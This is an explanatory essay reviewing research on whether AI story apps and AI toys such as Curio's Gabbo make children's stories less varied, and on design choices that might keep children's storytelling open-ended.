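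Safety training and the hidden instructions in children's apps could narrow stories further. An app that must avoid anything frightening will steer every child away from the same subjects, such as wolves. Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers trained models towards neutral language to reduce bias, and that this helped to remove female animals. Their best evidence is the difference between models from the same company. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, while GPT-4o made 40%. This suggests that training choices affect the result, but it does not show which choices.

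More randomness does little by itself to increase variety. It barely changed the animals' sex, and Wenger and Kenett got nonsense when they turned it up far enough. Instructions to vary one narrow feature can work. In the study of names, the strictest instructions cut the favourites to between 3 and 13 appearances per batch. A general instruction to be original is less promising. Thirty separate conversations may all produce the same "original" idea, because the model has no access in one conversation to what it wrote in the others.

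Asking a model for several ideas at once partly avoids that problem, because the model can make the ideas in one list differ from each other. But if thirty children all pick the first of five ideas, the other four add no variety. Nguyen and colleagues got more variety in most cases by choosing at random from five models and a set of invented personalities. This also suggests that models aren't entirely interchangeable, despite their similarities.

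The most natural source of variety is the detail users add to their requests. If a hundred children ask only for a bedtime story about a cat, the model has no way to distinguish their requests. If one child adds that the cat is afraid of the neighbour's trombone, the likely continuations change for that child alone. The human plans in the chain experiment probably added variety in the same way.

### One broadcaster and a million viewers

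Critics of television worried that millions of children would remember the same pictures. A single AI company can also reach millions of people, and researchers at the University of Southern California have argued that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think. Grimmett notes in *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that their paper was an opinion piece, not an experiment.

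Unlike a television viewer, though, a child can change an AI's story, and the experiments on adults suggest that this keeps stories varied to the extent that the person supplies the events. A child who just asks for a story is much more like a television viewer, except that other children who ask will get similar stories rather than the same one.

AI may be worse than broadcasting in two respects. A viewer tired of one programme could change channels and find something quite different, but a child who changes chatbots may get a story with the same setting, such as a lighthouse. Television programmes also come to an end, while the plots a model tends to produce will keep recurring for as long as the company keeps the model in service.

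The effect on variety also depends on what the AI replaces. If thirty children ask an app for stories instead of making up their own, the stories will probably be less varied. But if the children would otherwise have watched the same cartoon, thirty different requests to an app might well increase the variety. The experiments on adults compare AI with people inventing alone, which is the right comparison for a writing lesson but perhaps not for free time at home, when a child might otherwise watch television.

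### Adults wrote all of these stories

All of these writing experiments tested adults, most of whom were paid to do a short task online. They had good reason to take the AI's idea and finish quickly. A child making up a story for fun doesn't have that incentive, but may have other reasons to follow the AI.

The youngest children know fewer plots, so they have less to compare with the app's suggestion and are less likely than adults to recognise a cliché, such as yet another character called Elara. Children also tend to give an AI shorter answers than they give a person, and a model given little detail produces its usual story. In school, thirty children may use the same app with the same hidden instructions and the same assignment, which is close to the conditions in which the adults' answers converged most.

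Other things could limit this effect in children. They go off the subject, and a story that includes a real hamster, last week's nosebleed and a complaint about peas is hard for any model to make like other children's stories. Children's unaided stories may also be less varied than adults assume. If eleven children in a class would have written about a princess or a football match anyway, there is less variety for an AI to remove.

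## What observers see when children play with talking and AI toys

Three-year-olds can talk to an AI toy even though they can't type a story into a chatbot. When researchers watched children with these toys, the children quizzed the toys, got annoyed with them and sometimes made fun of them. The researchers rarely saw a child sit back and let the toy make everything up. But unlike an ordinary teddy bear, the toys interrupted or rejected some of the children's pretending.

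### Toys that talked before AI

Older talking toys played a few prerecorded lines. One worry was that children would act out those lines instead of thinking of their own. Bergen (2003), in *Preschool Children's Social Cognition and Language during Play*, compared preschoolers' play with talking and non-talking Rescue Heroes action figures. Because the toys were otherwise similar, this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the voice. Bergen wrote that nobody yet knew whether such toys made children's play more or less creative.

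Yuill, Hinske and colleagues (2014), in *How getting noticed helps getting on*, made the same kind of comparison with a toy castle that could play a matching sound when a child put a figure in certain places. A ghost in the tower might howl, and a knight on the drawbridge might shout "Defend the castle!" At a German school, 16 groups of three children, aged 6 to 11, played for 20 minutes with the sound either on or off, chosen at random. Groups with the sound on spent more than twice as long playing together as groups with it off.

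A second experiment, with 33 children aged 7 to 9 at a British school, also tested the stories they made up. Over two sessions totaling nearly an hour, children whose castle had the sound on played together for about 32 minutes on average, compared with about 16 for those with the sound off. The researchers then switched off the sound for everyone and asked each group to make up a story and act it out. Raters who didn't know which castle a group had played with gave the talking-castle stories 9.2 out of 12 for creativity, and the others 7.3.

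Yuill and colleagues think the sounds helped by getting the other children's attention. Children's attempts to show or tell the others something succeeded 68% of the time with the sound on and 52% with it off. The silent-castle groups also spent much of their story time arguing about what the story should be. Talking-castle groups argued too, but got further with their stories. In one of these, a child speaking as the king says that somebody stole his crown, and another child says the king is supposed to have lost it under a tree.

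This experiment had only 11 groups, and a teacher decided which children played together. The difference in creativity is statistically significant only in a test that checks for improvement but not for harm. The raters judged each story as a whole and didn't count what it had borrowed, so a group that built its plot on "Defend the castle!" could still have scored well.

The castle played one line when somebody moved a figure and then stopped, so most of the game was up to the children. An AI toy answers what the child says and often asks a question back, which makes it more like another player.

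### Eight children and three Curio toys

In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Gabbo, Grem and Grok, three soft toys made by the company Curio. The children came to the University of Washington for two sessions in October 2025. Two or three children shared each toy, with an adult beside them. The children played freely, wrote down what they liked and disliked, and finished comic strips about things that might go wrong with an AI toy.

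At first the children treated the toys like new classmates. They asked for names, birthdays and favourite colours, and squealed when one toy said its favourite number was seven. One boy tickled a toy's toes and was disappointed that it didn't laugh.

Children's attempts to make up stories with the toys went badly. A girl, Nina, asked Grem for a story and later told it to continue, but it stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. She shook it, asked whether it was awake and tried again. Then she concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work." Other children couldn't make a toy stop. The toys switched off at the words "go to sleep", but a boy, Elias, said "go to bed", and his toy kept suggesting things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

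Then some of the children turned against the toys. Elias told his toy that he was smarter than it, and when it agreed that he was really smart, he called it fake. When he said he was in college and the toy was in pre-K, the American school year for four-year-olds, it cheerfully suggested having some fun in pre-K. Other children called the toys ugly or evil, and one joked about throwing hers in the ocean. The toys stayed friendly whatever the children said, and Dangol and colleagues think this encouraged the children to go further.

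Dangol and colleagues conclude that the toys limited children's creative exploration by steering them back to set activities or to Curio's app. That is probably true of Nina's story. But some of the mockery was pretend play. Elias and his partner told their toy, "Stop. You're arrested", and other children asked to put a toy in timeout. One boy invented two roles, college student for himself and preschooler for his toy, which gave him a reason to boss it about. The toy was a poor partner in this game, but its mistakes gave him something to play with.

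These children may have been unusually quick to find fault because they regularly helped the university's researchers design technology and were asked in the session what they disliked. A child playing alone at home with a new toy might be more patient. The researchers also had no comparison group with ordinary soft toys, so we can't tell how much the children would have invented with those.

### A present that the toy couldn't open

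The children in a British study were younger, between three and five, when pretending takes up much more of their play. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. The researchers kept the study small so they could examine the play closely. They found that the toy was bad at pretend play.

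In one exchange, a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present. The child had invented an object and given the toy a part to play, as the one receiving it. Gabbo replied, "I can't open the present." The game could have continued from there, because the reply implies that there is a present. A friend pretending to be a bear with clumsy paws might say the same thing and wait for the child to help. But Gabbo then changed the subject, so the child had no chance to say what was inside.

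Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, describes how Evie, aged three, wanted to put Gabbo to bed. The toy told her that it never got tired and was always ready for more fun. A child playing the baby might also refuse to go to bed, but she would still be playing the baby, and the child playing the parent could insist. Gabbo's answer didn't fit the role of a baby at all, so Evie could carry on with the game only by ignoring it.

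If Gabbo worked as it did in Washington, the exact words "go to sleep" would have switched it off. That wouldn't have allowed much pretend play either, since a child who puts a toy to bed may want it to snore or ask for a glass of water. The toy's hidden instructions may be part of the problem, because a toy that has to stay cheerful and keep the conversation going can't respond well when a child puts it to bed.

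An ordinary teddy bear has the advantage that a child can pretend it likes every present and is ready for bed at any time. Other children do disagree, and learning to persuade them is part of playing together. Children had little chance to do that with Gabbo. According to Restin, it didn't listen while it was talking, and it interrupted children when they paused for a second mid-thought. The worry about fast pacing therefore applies to this toy as well as to television.

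*A super-duper awesome pet*, the Cambridge team's paper on the play sessions, reports that Gabbo also had trouble when children wanted to include other people in their games. The toy sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's.

In one game that did work, a girl called Charlotte got Gabbo to join an imaginary spaceship race. The toy suggested counting down from three, she said "Two, one", and it finished with "Blast off!" This was clearly shared pretend play, and a good use for a talking toy. But the countdown was Gabbo's suggestion, and a predictable one for a space game. The exchange is better evidence that such a toy can keep a game going than that it can help a child invent one.

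### Toys that children set up themselves

Children may pretend better with a toy if they decide who it is. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 brought their own toys to a two-week summer-school workshop. They photographed each toy and described its job, personality and rules. A language model then played the role of the toy on a school computer, by text or voice.

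These characters often went along with a pretend situation. One child invented accidents for a toy Lamborghini, and the toy described the results. When the child asked what would happen if a wreck fell on it, the toy said it would get a tiny scratch on its "shiny golden body". When the child moved the damage to the windscreen, the toy said it would have trouble seeing the road.

Another child had given a toy shark a job at the Krusty Krab, the burger restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The shark said it was at work with Mr Krabs, the owner, so the child ordered a burger. Instead of serving a pretend burger, the shark told a joke about a burger that went to the doctor. The child ignored the joke and asked where Mr Krabs was, and the shark said he was probably in his office counting his treasure. Then the child asked whether the shark was off work. The game continued because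 the child kept returning to the restaurant, although by then the toy was supplying most of the details and the setting came from the cartoon.

Xiao and colleagues classed 61% of the children's messages as tests of what the toy was like, knew or could do. Some certainly were, such as a request to multiply 16 by 17. But a child who asks where Mr Krabs is may only be playing, and one who tells a toy polar bear to fly may be testing and playing at once. So this classification probably understates how much the children pretended.

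The researchers also found 58 episodes in which a toy didn't behave as the child expected. In 36 of these, the toy contradicted something already settled, such as its name, and the children nearly always corrected it. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that children defer to an AI, but these were the children's own toys, and some lessons had taught them to look for the AI's mistakes. The model was also small, with 3 billion parameters, and larger models should get names wrong less often.

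### Chatbots and storybooks

Children had been just as critical of AI that was not in a soft toy. The Decoder (2024) describes six workshops in which researchers from the Universities of Washington and Michigan watched twelve children aged 7 to 13 use ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and a music generator. The children found the AI's language too formal for what they wanted to make, and were frustrated when it had little information about subjects they considered themselves experts on. Some then explained more or changed their request, while others switched to a new idea. The children tried harder when they cared about the subject.

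The children objected to some uses even when the AI did well. Many thought an AI-written birthday card would be disappointing, and some said an AI-generated book would weaken the connection between author and reader. A current chatbot would have less trouble dropping the formal tone than those older tools did, but better writing wouldn't answer the objection to the birthday card.

A child has much less to do in a storybook app. In *Did a robot write that?*, Ratner, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested one such app, Let's Story, with eleven children aged three to nine, each with a parent. The researchers worked with the app's makers, who used the tests to improve it before launch. The child picks one each from three plots, ten settings, ten characters and three themes (900 combinations), then listens to an AI-generated story.

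The stories did not captivate the children. One asked, "Did a robot write that?", and they often noticed that the pictures didn't match the words. Parents found the stories lacking in humour and drama, and several children couldn't summarise what had happened in theirs. This is also a bad sign for the stimulation hypothesis, since a child is unlikely to build new games out of a story she can't remember. Parents did like the questions the makers added for them to discuss with their children during the story.

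### Who does the imagining?

Critics of AI toys think the toys take over work that children should do. *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026), published in November by Brookings, an American think tank, says that "a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy" and argues that AI toys often break this rule. Jason Yip, one of the researchers who ran the Washington sessions, says in the University of Washington's *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that children have always used their own imagination to make toys move and talk, but now "the toy has this imitation of imagination". He is less certain than Brookings about the effects, and adds that nobody knows how long children will even want to play with such toys.

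Others see possible benefits. Rosalsky (2026), in *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, an article for the American broadcaster NPR, reports that a leading child-development expert sees promise in AI toys but fears that they will crowd out human relationships. Curio describes Gabbo as a companion that sparks creativity, and Grem as one that loves storytelling. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge research thought that AI toys could help children learn to communicate. The hopes reported in *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, the team's paper on people who work with young children, also concern language. These hopes lend little support to Curio's claim about creativity, because a toy could well teach a child new words without making her games more inventive.

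Nina, Elias and the owner of the shark all worked hard rather than passively absorbing a toy's ideas, but not all of that work was imaginative. Nina spent her effort on getting Grem to respond, and Evie had to deal with a toy that wouldn't go to bed. The toys interrupted these children's play more than they competed to tell the story. Brookings' percentages don't capture this, because a child can do 90% of the work without inventing anything.

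The fear about human relationships matters for imagination too. The children who played with the talking castle made up their best-rated stories with each other, and the sounds seem to have helped by drawing them together. A toy that talks with one child at a time could draw children apart, especially if it can't tell who is speaking.

These observations come from very few children. The Washington and Cambridge sessions involved 22 in total, all playing with one company's toys while adults watched. Spichak reports that the Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies, all published before toys with modern language models became common. One or two sessions mostly capture a child's first impressions. Children who spend the first half-hour finding out what a toy can do might be bored with it a few days later, or might only then begin to play properly.

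Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may behave differently by February because the company can update its software. Newer models should remove much of what annoyed the children, but that annoyance may also have kept them from letting the toy take over the game. Gabbo couldn't open the present. A better toy might play along by opening it at once and announcing that it contains a golden crown, but that would leave the child with one less thing to make up.

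The castle experiment offers a way to find out which matters more. Researchers could lend families the same soft toy for several months, with the voice switched on in some homes and off in others, and record who decides what is in the presents.

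## Design choices that might keep storytelling open-ended

When a child offers an AI toy an imaginary present, the toy can say what is inside or ask the child. The company behind the toy largely decides which it does, so a toy that takes over children's stories could be redesigned. Researchers have proposed many ways to redesign such toys but have seldom checked whether the changes make children's ideas more original. More often, they have measured how much children contribute or asked whether children enjoyed the activity.

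| Design choice | Problem it addresses | Evidence from children |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or single words instead of finished passages | Passivity | Specific questions get more answers; no comparison of words with passages |
| Child speaks first | Fixation on the AI's idea, or deference to it | None; inferred |
| Several distant ideas | Predictable plots | Mixed results for originality |
| Random variation in suggestions | Sameness across stories | None; inferred from adults |
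| Pictures late or not at all | Ready-made images | Television experiments only |
| Playing along with pretence | Interrupted play | Observation only |
| Physical pieces | Passivity | Participation, without a comparison |
| No branded characters | Re-enacted scripts | One small television experiment |
| Showing gaps without filling them | Supplied words | More complete descriptions of pictures |
| Help adjusted to skill | Too much help, or too little | None; inferred |
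| An adult who joins in | Passivity | More imaginative play after television |
| An ending that leads to play | Displacement | None; inferred |

### One story, two versions

Suppose six-year-old Mina tells an app that a penguin has lost its shadow. In both versions below, bold type marks what the app adds to the story.

> The app says **an owl** saw **the shadow run into the forest** and asks whether the penguin should **follow the owl**. Mina says yes. The app says they find the shadow **asleep under a tree**, and that it left because it was **lonely**. It asks whether they should **be friends again**. Mina says yes.

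> The app asks how the penguin found out. Mina says it was sunny and there was only one of him. The app asks where he looked first. "In the fridge, because it's dark." The app says that **he opens the door**, and asks what he sees. "All the shadows. They were too hot."

In the first version, the app adds six things to the story and Mina adds nothing after her opening idea. She answers both of the app's questions, but only has to say yes. In the second version, the app adds one small event, and she can't answer any of its questions with a yes.

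The second version still steers Mina, because asking where the penguin looked implies that he wants his shadow back. She might have been about to say that he was glad to be rid of it. "What happened then?" would have left more open, but a child with no idea ready may find it much harder to answer.

### Questions that get an answer

In *Tinker Tales*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how children respond to specific and general questions. Ten children aged 6 to 8 made stories at home with an AI, in sessions of about half an hour. At each of four stages, the AI wrote a short draft from things the child had chosen, asked the child about it, and rewrote it to include the answer. In one session it asked specific questions, such as what else the characters might do or why something had happened. In the other it asked whether the child wanted to add anything.

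Children added to the story in 90% of their replies to questions about what else might happen, and in all their replies to questions about why. When they were given a general invitation to add something, they did so only 37% of the time. Part of this large difference comes from the wording, because a child can politely decline an invitation, and "The story is perfect" is a proper answer to one. A fairer general question would have been "What happens next?"

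The percentages also don't measure originality. "To find treasure" and the idea that the characters had used a magic hat to disappear counted equally as contributions. The questions were also about a draft the AI had written. One child chose a cave, a lantern and the feeling "scared", and the AI added a sleeping dragon. When asked what the characters might do, the child said that the rabbit would scream and wake the dragon, and later that the bear wanted to be friends with it. These are good ideas, but they build on the AI's dragon. Specific questions seem to help passive children contribute, but seem to do little to open up a plot the AI has already chosen.

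Suggesting single words leaves more of the plot to the child than supplying finished passages. StoryPrompt, for example, offered only keywords and left every sentence to the children. But no study has tested the difference by giving some children words and others finished passages. For children who accept every keyword without a plan, Fan and colleagues suggest following the word with a question, such as how the object came into the story.

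Too many questions can make a storytelling game feel like an interview. When set to ask specific questions, the Tinker Tales AI asked eight during the story and four afterwards. When it asked about the characters' feelings, children contributed nothing in 38% of their replies, often just saying "no" or "nothing". Ye and colleagues limited their storytelling system, Colin, to two questions during the story because young children have short attention spans. They thought strong storytellers might manage three to five. Nobody has tested how many is best. Children should probably also be able to give the AI a turn by saying "you do this bit", as they do with each other.

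### Letting the child go first

A child who hears the app's idea first may defer to it or find it hard to think of anything else. The obvious remedy is to ask for the child's idea first. Tinker Tales opened each session this way. One child proposed "a big monster with big eyes, long feet, and lots of arms" and decided that somebody would kick it and it would die. In the story, the characters fought the monster and won. Other children asked only for a funny story, so the AI supplied nearly all the ideas.

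Going first therefore helps a child who already has an idea, but does little for one who doesn't. No experiment has varied who speaks first and measured the originality of children's stories. The closest evidence comes from adults. When a person wrote the plan, their stories kept about half of the variety that AI otherwise removed.

The child also needs enough time to think. Gabbo, the soft toy in the Cambridge study, interrupted children who paused for a second. In Colin, the child presses a button to start recording and presses it again to stop, so a pause can't end the child's turn. This is a simple solution to fast pacing, although a three-year-old may forget to press the button.

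### Unusual ideas, and different ones for each child

An app that makes suggestions could offer several unlikely ideas instead of the most likely one. Researchers have tested how this choice affects originality more directly than they have for most of the others, with mixed results. Children who heard unusual uses for objects then thought of more creative uses for other objects. But a robot that offered original story ideas didn't make children's own ideas more original, and distant keywords in StoryPrompt were not associated with higher marks than close ones.

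One reason may be that children want different things from a suggestion. In StoryPrompt, younger children tended to choose distant words and older children tended to choose close ones, though the trend was weak enough to be chance. A fourth-grader searched for particular words, such as "witch", to fit scenes he had planned. When a search failed, he noticed "forest elf" and added a new character. A distant word was useful to him as an alternative, but he would have been annoyed to get only distant words.

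Unusual suggestions don't make a class's stories more varied if every child gets the same ones. Suppose each of thirty children uses one idea drawn at random from a list. If the list has ten equally likely ideas, about 44 of the 435 pairs of children will share one on average, compared with about two pairs if it has 200. Simply telling a language model to be surprising may have the same effect as using a short list, because models tend to repeat the same ideas.

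A developer could instead have the software draw from a long list written by people, or choose at random among several models, which increased variety in most cases in an experiment with adults. Some draws will fit the story poorly, and someone has to check the longer list for unsuitable material. No experiment has tested either method with children. A proper test would have to compare stories across the whole group.

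### Leaving the pictures to the child

Yale Alumni Magazine reports that the psychologist Dorothy Singer once compared notes with her brothers about Buck Rogers, the hero of a radio serial, and each had a powerful but different image of him. Later she saw a music video for a song she had enjoyed imagining scenes to, and couldn't get the video's scenes out of her mind. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the experiments in which children invented somewhat more after hearing a story than after watching it.

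An app can leave pictures out or wait to show them until the child has described the scene. Fan and colleagues suggest asking children what a picture should show before the system draws it, then asking how the result differs from what they had imagined. Their data offer slight support for having children compare the picture with their story. Children who asked for more redrawings told more coherent and better organised stories, though not more creative ones. But better storytellers also tended to ask for more redrawings, which explains part of the link.

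An app without pictures would spare children the work of drawing, as StoryPrompt did, as long as nobody asked them to draw. Researchers could easily test the pictures' effect by turning them off for half the children, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

### Playing along, and how far

When a child offers an imaginary present, an app can accept the pretence by treating the present as real, and extend it by adding something for the child to use. In the Cambridge observations, games faltered when Gabbo rejected the pretence or changed the subject, which suggests that these responses matter. The observations don't show how much more children would have invented with a toy that played along.

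When children contributed something, the AI in Tinker Tales worked all of it into the next draft 90% of the time and part of it the rest of the time. It was less good at leaving children room to develop their ideas. After one child said that the bear wanted to befriend the dragon, the AI wrote that the bear stepped forward, spoke gently and gave the others hope by its courage. It could have had the bear hold out a paw and then asked the child what the dragon did.

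Colin's written instructions set firmer limits. Under these instructions, the model should work the child's answer into the story if possible, but repeat its question if the answer doesn't fit at all. Repeating the question makes sense when a child starts talking about lunch. But the best ideas may also seem not to fit. In a story about a lost penguin, for example, the model could easily treat a fridge full of shadows as irrelevant.

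The model must also convey the story's lesson whatever the child says. In one of Colin's examples, a turtle throws away his heavy shell, other animals find uses for it, and children are supposed to learn to value what makes them different. A child might want the turtle to be faster and happier without his shell. Colin is designed to guide such a child back to the lesson, which may be good teaching but makes the story less open-ended.

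### Pieces to arrange

In Tinker Tales, children arranged physical pieces on a board whose four sides represented the start, journey, climax and end of the story. They chose their characters from a rabbit, a bear, a bird, a frog and a lion. At each stage they picked one of seven places, one of seven objects and one of seven feelings, and scanned the pieces with a phone. This allowed 343 combinations per stage, and the child made three decisions before the AI wrote anything.

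But every child used the same small set of pieces, and no children told stories with the same AI but without the board, so we can't tell what the pieces added or whether they made the stories more alike. Labels also narrow how children use the pieces, since a token marked "boat" will usually be a boat. In an interview published in 2013, *Reflections on Pretend Play, Imagination, and Child Development*, Dorothy and Jerome Singer call a box probably one of the best toys a child can have, because they had seen children use one as a boat, a car and a spaceship. Adding a few blank tokens would let children decide what those pieces represent.

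Letting children choose the elements of a story does little to keep it open-ended if the AI then writes all of it. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (Valdivia and Burelli, 2026) describes YOLI, a storytelling board for children aged 3 to 6. The children choose tiles for the hero, the place and other elements. The AI adds a surprise, such as Santa Claus, writes the whole story and has it read aloud. If the children hesitate, it may encourage them to imagine their hero flying or finding treasure. But the board sends only the tiles to the model that writes the story, so the model can't use what the children imagined.

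A second model checks how well each draft uses the tiles, and the first model revises the draft in response. Valdivia and Burelli tested this on about a thousand combinations of tiles, without children, and the scores the second model gave rose with each round. The check could be more useful if the second model flagged events the children hadn't chosen and the first removed them.

The pieces in Tinker Tales don't depict famous characters, which avoids one source of ready-made scripts. In the Smurf experiment, first-graders borrowed far more characters from the cartoon when they also had toys of its heroes. That experiment involved only a few pairs of children and no AI, so the case for avoiding branded characters is plausible but weakly supported.

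Children also bring branded characters into their stories, like the child who gave a toy shark a job in SpongeBob's restaurant. An app that refused to talk about the restaurant would be rejecting the child's own idea. A better design would accept branded characters when a child introduces them, but would not introduce any itself or draw on their usual plots. A company that sells the toys may be reluctant to do this.

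### Showing a gap without filling it

Even a good question directs what a child thinks about next. In *Tellimation*, Cavez, Olszewski and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a system that points without speaking. They cite an experiment in which children explored a new toy more narrowly, and discovered fewer of its functions, after direct instruction.

Tellimation shows children a series of pictures to put into words. If a child leaves something out or gets something wrong, part of the picture moves. For example, when a child says only that a dog is sitting and smiling, the scene darkens around the old man whose lap it is on. Other animations use motion lines to hint at an action or tears to hint at a feeling. None of the 20 animations gives the child a word to repeat.

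Twelve children aged 7 to 11 with language difficulties told stories using the software, with its animations on and with them off. The software looked for gaps in the stories in both cases. When the animations were on, children addressed 46% of the gaps the next time they spoke, compared with 13% when they were off. The animations clearly made a difference, but no children got spoken questions instead, so the experiment can't show that pointing to a gap works better than asking about it.

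The system also wasn't designed to encourage invention, because the pictures already determined what happened. One child said a boy was getting closer to his home, when the picture showed him being given a new balloon in a park. After an exclamation mark appeared above the boy, the child said he was really excited to have a balloon. Cavez and colleagues treat this as an improvement, which it was for the task. In an open-ended story, the same cue would have led the child to drop an idea.

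The approach could still work for invented stories if the gap had no correct answer. After Mina says that the penguin sits down to dinner, an app could show an empty second chair and let her decide whether anyone is coming. But Mina might not notice the chair, or might take it for a mistake. When adults tested the animations, the three they found hardest to interpret pointed to something unnamed, hidden or missing.

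### Fitting the help to the child

StoryPrompt seemed to help weak storytellers and may have held back some strong ones. Any single level of help will probably suit some children badly. Fan and colleagues suggest letting children skip the keywords, type their own or do without pictures. That way, the software doesn't have to judge how well a child tells stories.

When help is optional, the children who need it may not take it. One third-grader kept asking StoryPrompt for new keywords but rejected any that didn't match the story he had already planned, and his finished story got low marks. A strong storyteller who is tired may accept help she doesn't need.

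Software can also adjust its help to the child's progress. Tellimation makes an animation more noticeable if a child repeats the same mistake, and fainter once the child gets that kind of thing right unprompted. A story app could likewise ask specific questions when a child is stuck and say little when the story is going well. This resembles Vygotsky's idea, since the help is meant to become unnecessary. But each child used Tellimation for only one session, which is too short to show whether anyone learned to do without it.

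A child's skill level may not be enough to decide what help the app should give, either. Fan and colleagues point out that two children with the same low mark can need different help if one has no ideas and the other has plenty but puts all her effort into drawing. More keywords might help the first child but would only give the second more to deal with.

### An adult who joins in

The Singers' research on television suggests that having a person nearby may matter as much as any feature of the software. The Strong, an American museum of play that holds their papers, says they began studying *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, a children's programme with a puppet land of make-believe, in 1974. They concluded that it could enhance imaginative play, but worked best when parents watched too and acted as "intermediaries" or "translators".

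In an experiment the Singers published in 1976, some preschoolers watched the programme without help, and others watched it with an adult who drew them into the make-believe. Another group played pretend games with an adult and didn't watch. Imaginative play increased most in that group, followed by the children who watched with an adult. Any claim that an AI and a parent together are good for a child's imagination should likewise be tested against a parent without an AI. However, the Singers measured play, not the originality of stories, and the adults in their experiment were there specifically to encourage pretending, unlike a parent who is busy cooking dinner.

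Parents can join in without much effort. In the 2013 interview, Dorothy Singer suggests that when a child dislikes how a film ends, a parent can ask, "How would you like to end it?" She sometimes wished that television producers would stop a programme and ask children how it should end. An AI can use the children's answers, which broadcasters could never do.

Colin involves parents differently. Before the story begins, a parent enters a text, picks a character, keywords and a lesson, and checks the outline and pictures, asking for new ones if necessary. The parent therefore edits the story rather than playing along, and settles much of it before the child has said anything. Children understood the stories' lessons better after using Colin than before, but the study didn't test what the parents' choices contributed. One of the youngest children liked Colin because it could tell many stories,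 while the child's father was "very busy with work" and told each story only once.

Parents may want something else. *Exploring Parent's Needs for Children-Centered AI to Support Preschoolers' Interactive Storytelling* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 parents of children aged 3 to 6. The parents had all used story technology, much of it simpler than today's chatbots. None thought AI could replace them. One mother wanted a "secret weapon" that would give her the answer to her son's question so that she could tell him herself. Another said reading aloud for 20 minutes a day often left her exhausted, and hoped a robot could do it.

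These wishes suggest two designs: an app that gives the parent ideas in private, and one that reads the story but leaves the conversation to the family. Both would keep the adult involved, but neither has been tested for its effect on children's originality. They also offer the least to children whose parents have no time, and those children may use these apps the most.

### Openness and safety

Because a child helps to create a conversation with AI, a company can't check every word in advance, as a broadcaster can with a programme. Some firms have responded by making the conversation less open. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, following lawsuits over harm to teenagers. It offered them a format called Stories instead, in which users pick characters and a genre and then make choices as the story goes on. Choosing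 between paths is safer than free conversation, but it leaves users less to invent.

A company could restrict what the AI says without restricting the child nearly as much. For example, an app could choose every reply from several hundred questions that people had checked. It would be unlikely to say anything frightening, and a child could still invent a fridge full of shadows. But if a child mentioned, perhaps as part of a story, that somebody at home was hurting him, a stock question such as "And what happened next?" would be a terrible answer. The app would need a way to recognise such a remark and get help from an adult.

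A storytelling app would also need to allow ordinary unpleasantness. Children's stories are full of monsters that get kicked to death, and an app that makes every monster apologise instead will be safe but dull. Nobody seems to have measured how much originality children lose when developers make content filters stricter.

Sonia Livingstone and Kruakae Pothong have studied children's free play in Britain. Their guidance for designers, *Playful by Design*, recommends that digital products support imagination, open-ended play and experimentation, while also keeping children safe and not exploiting them commercially. It is a helpful checklist because it counts a loss of open-ended play as a drawback of a safety measure. But it covers digital products in general and doesn't settle how strict a story app's filter should be.

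### Stopping while there is something left to play

Even a story app that does everything else well can displace imaginative play if it goes on too long. It could instead stop at an interesting point and suggest that the child carry on with toys, a friend or a pencil. The Singers watched children at a day-care centre play Peter Pan, Wendy and pirates the day after the children had seen the film on television. A story can therefore lead to play once the screen is off, although these children were using the film's characters.

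No published experiment appears to have compared ways of ending a session with an AI. Researchers could randomly assign children to an app that finishes the story or one that stops halfway, then record how long each child played afterwards and where the new events in their play came from. The unfinished story might lead children to play more, or only to ask for the app back more often.

Companies may not want to know whether a toy should send children away to play on their own, because such a toy is harder to sell as a constant companion. Gabbo, for example, was always ready for more fun. An app built to encourage play would stop the story as soon as Mina's penguin had opened the fridge, and let her work out which shadow was his.
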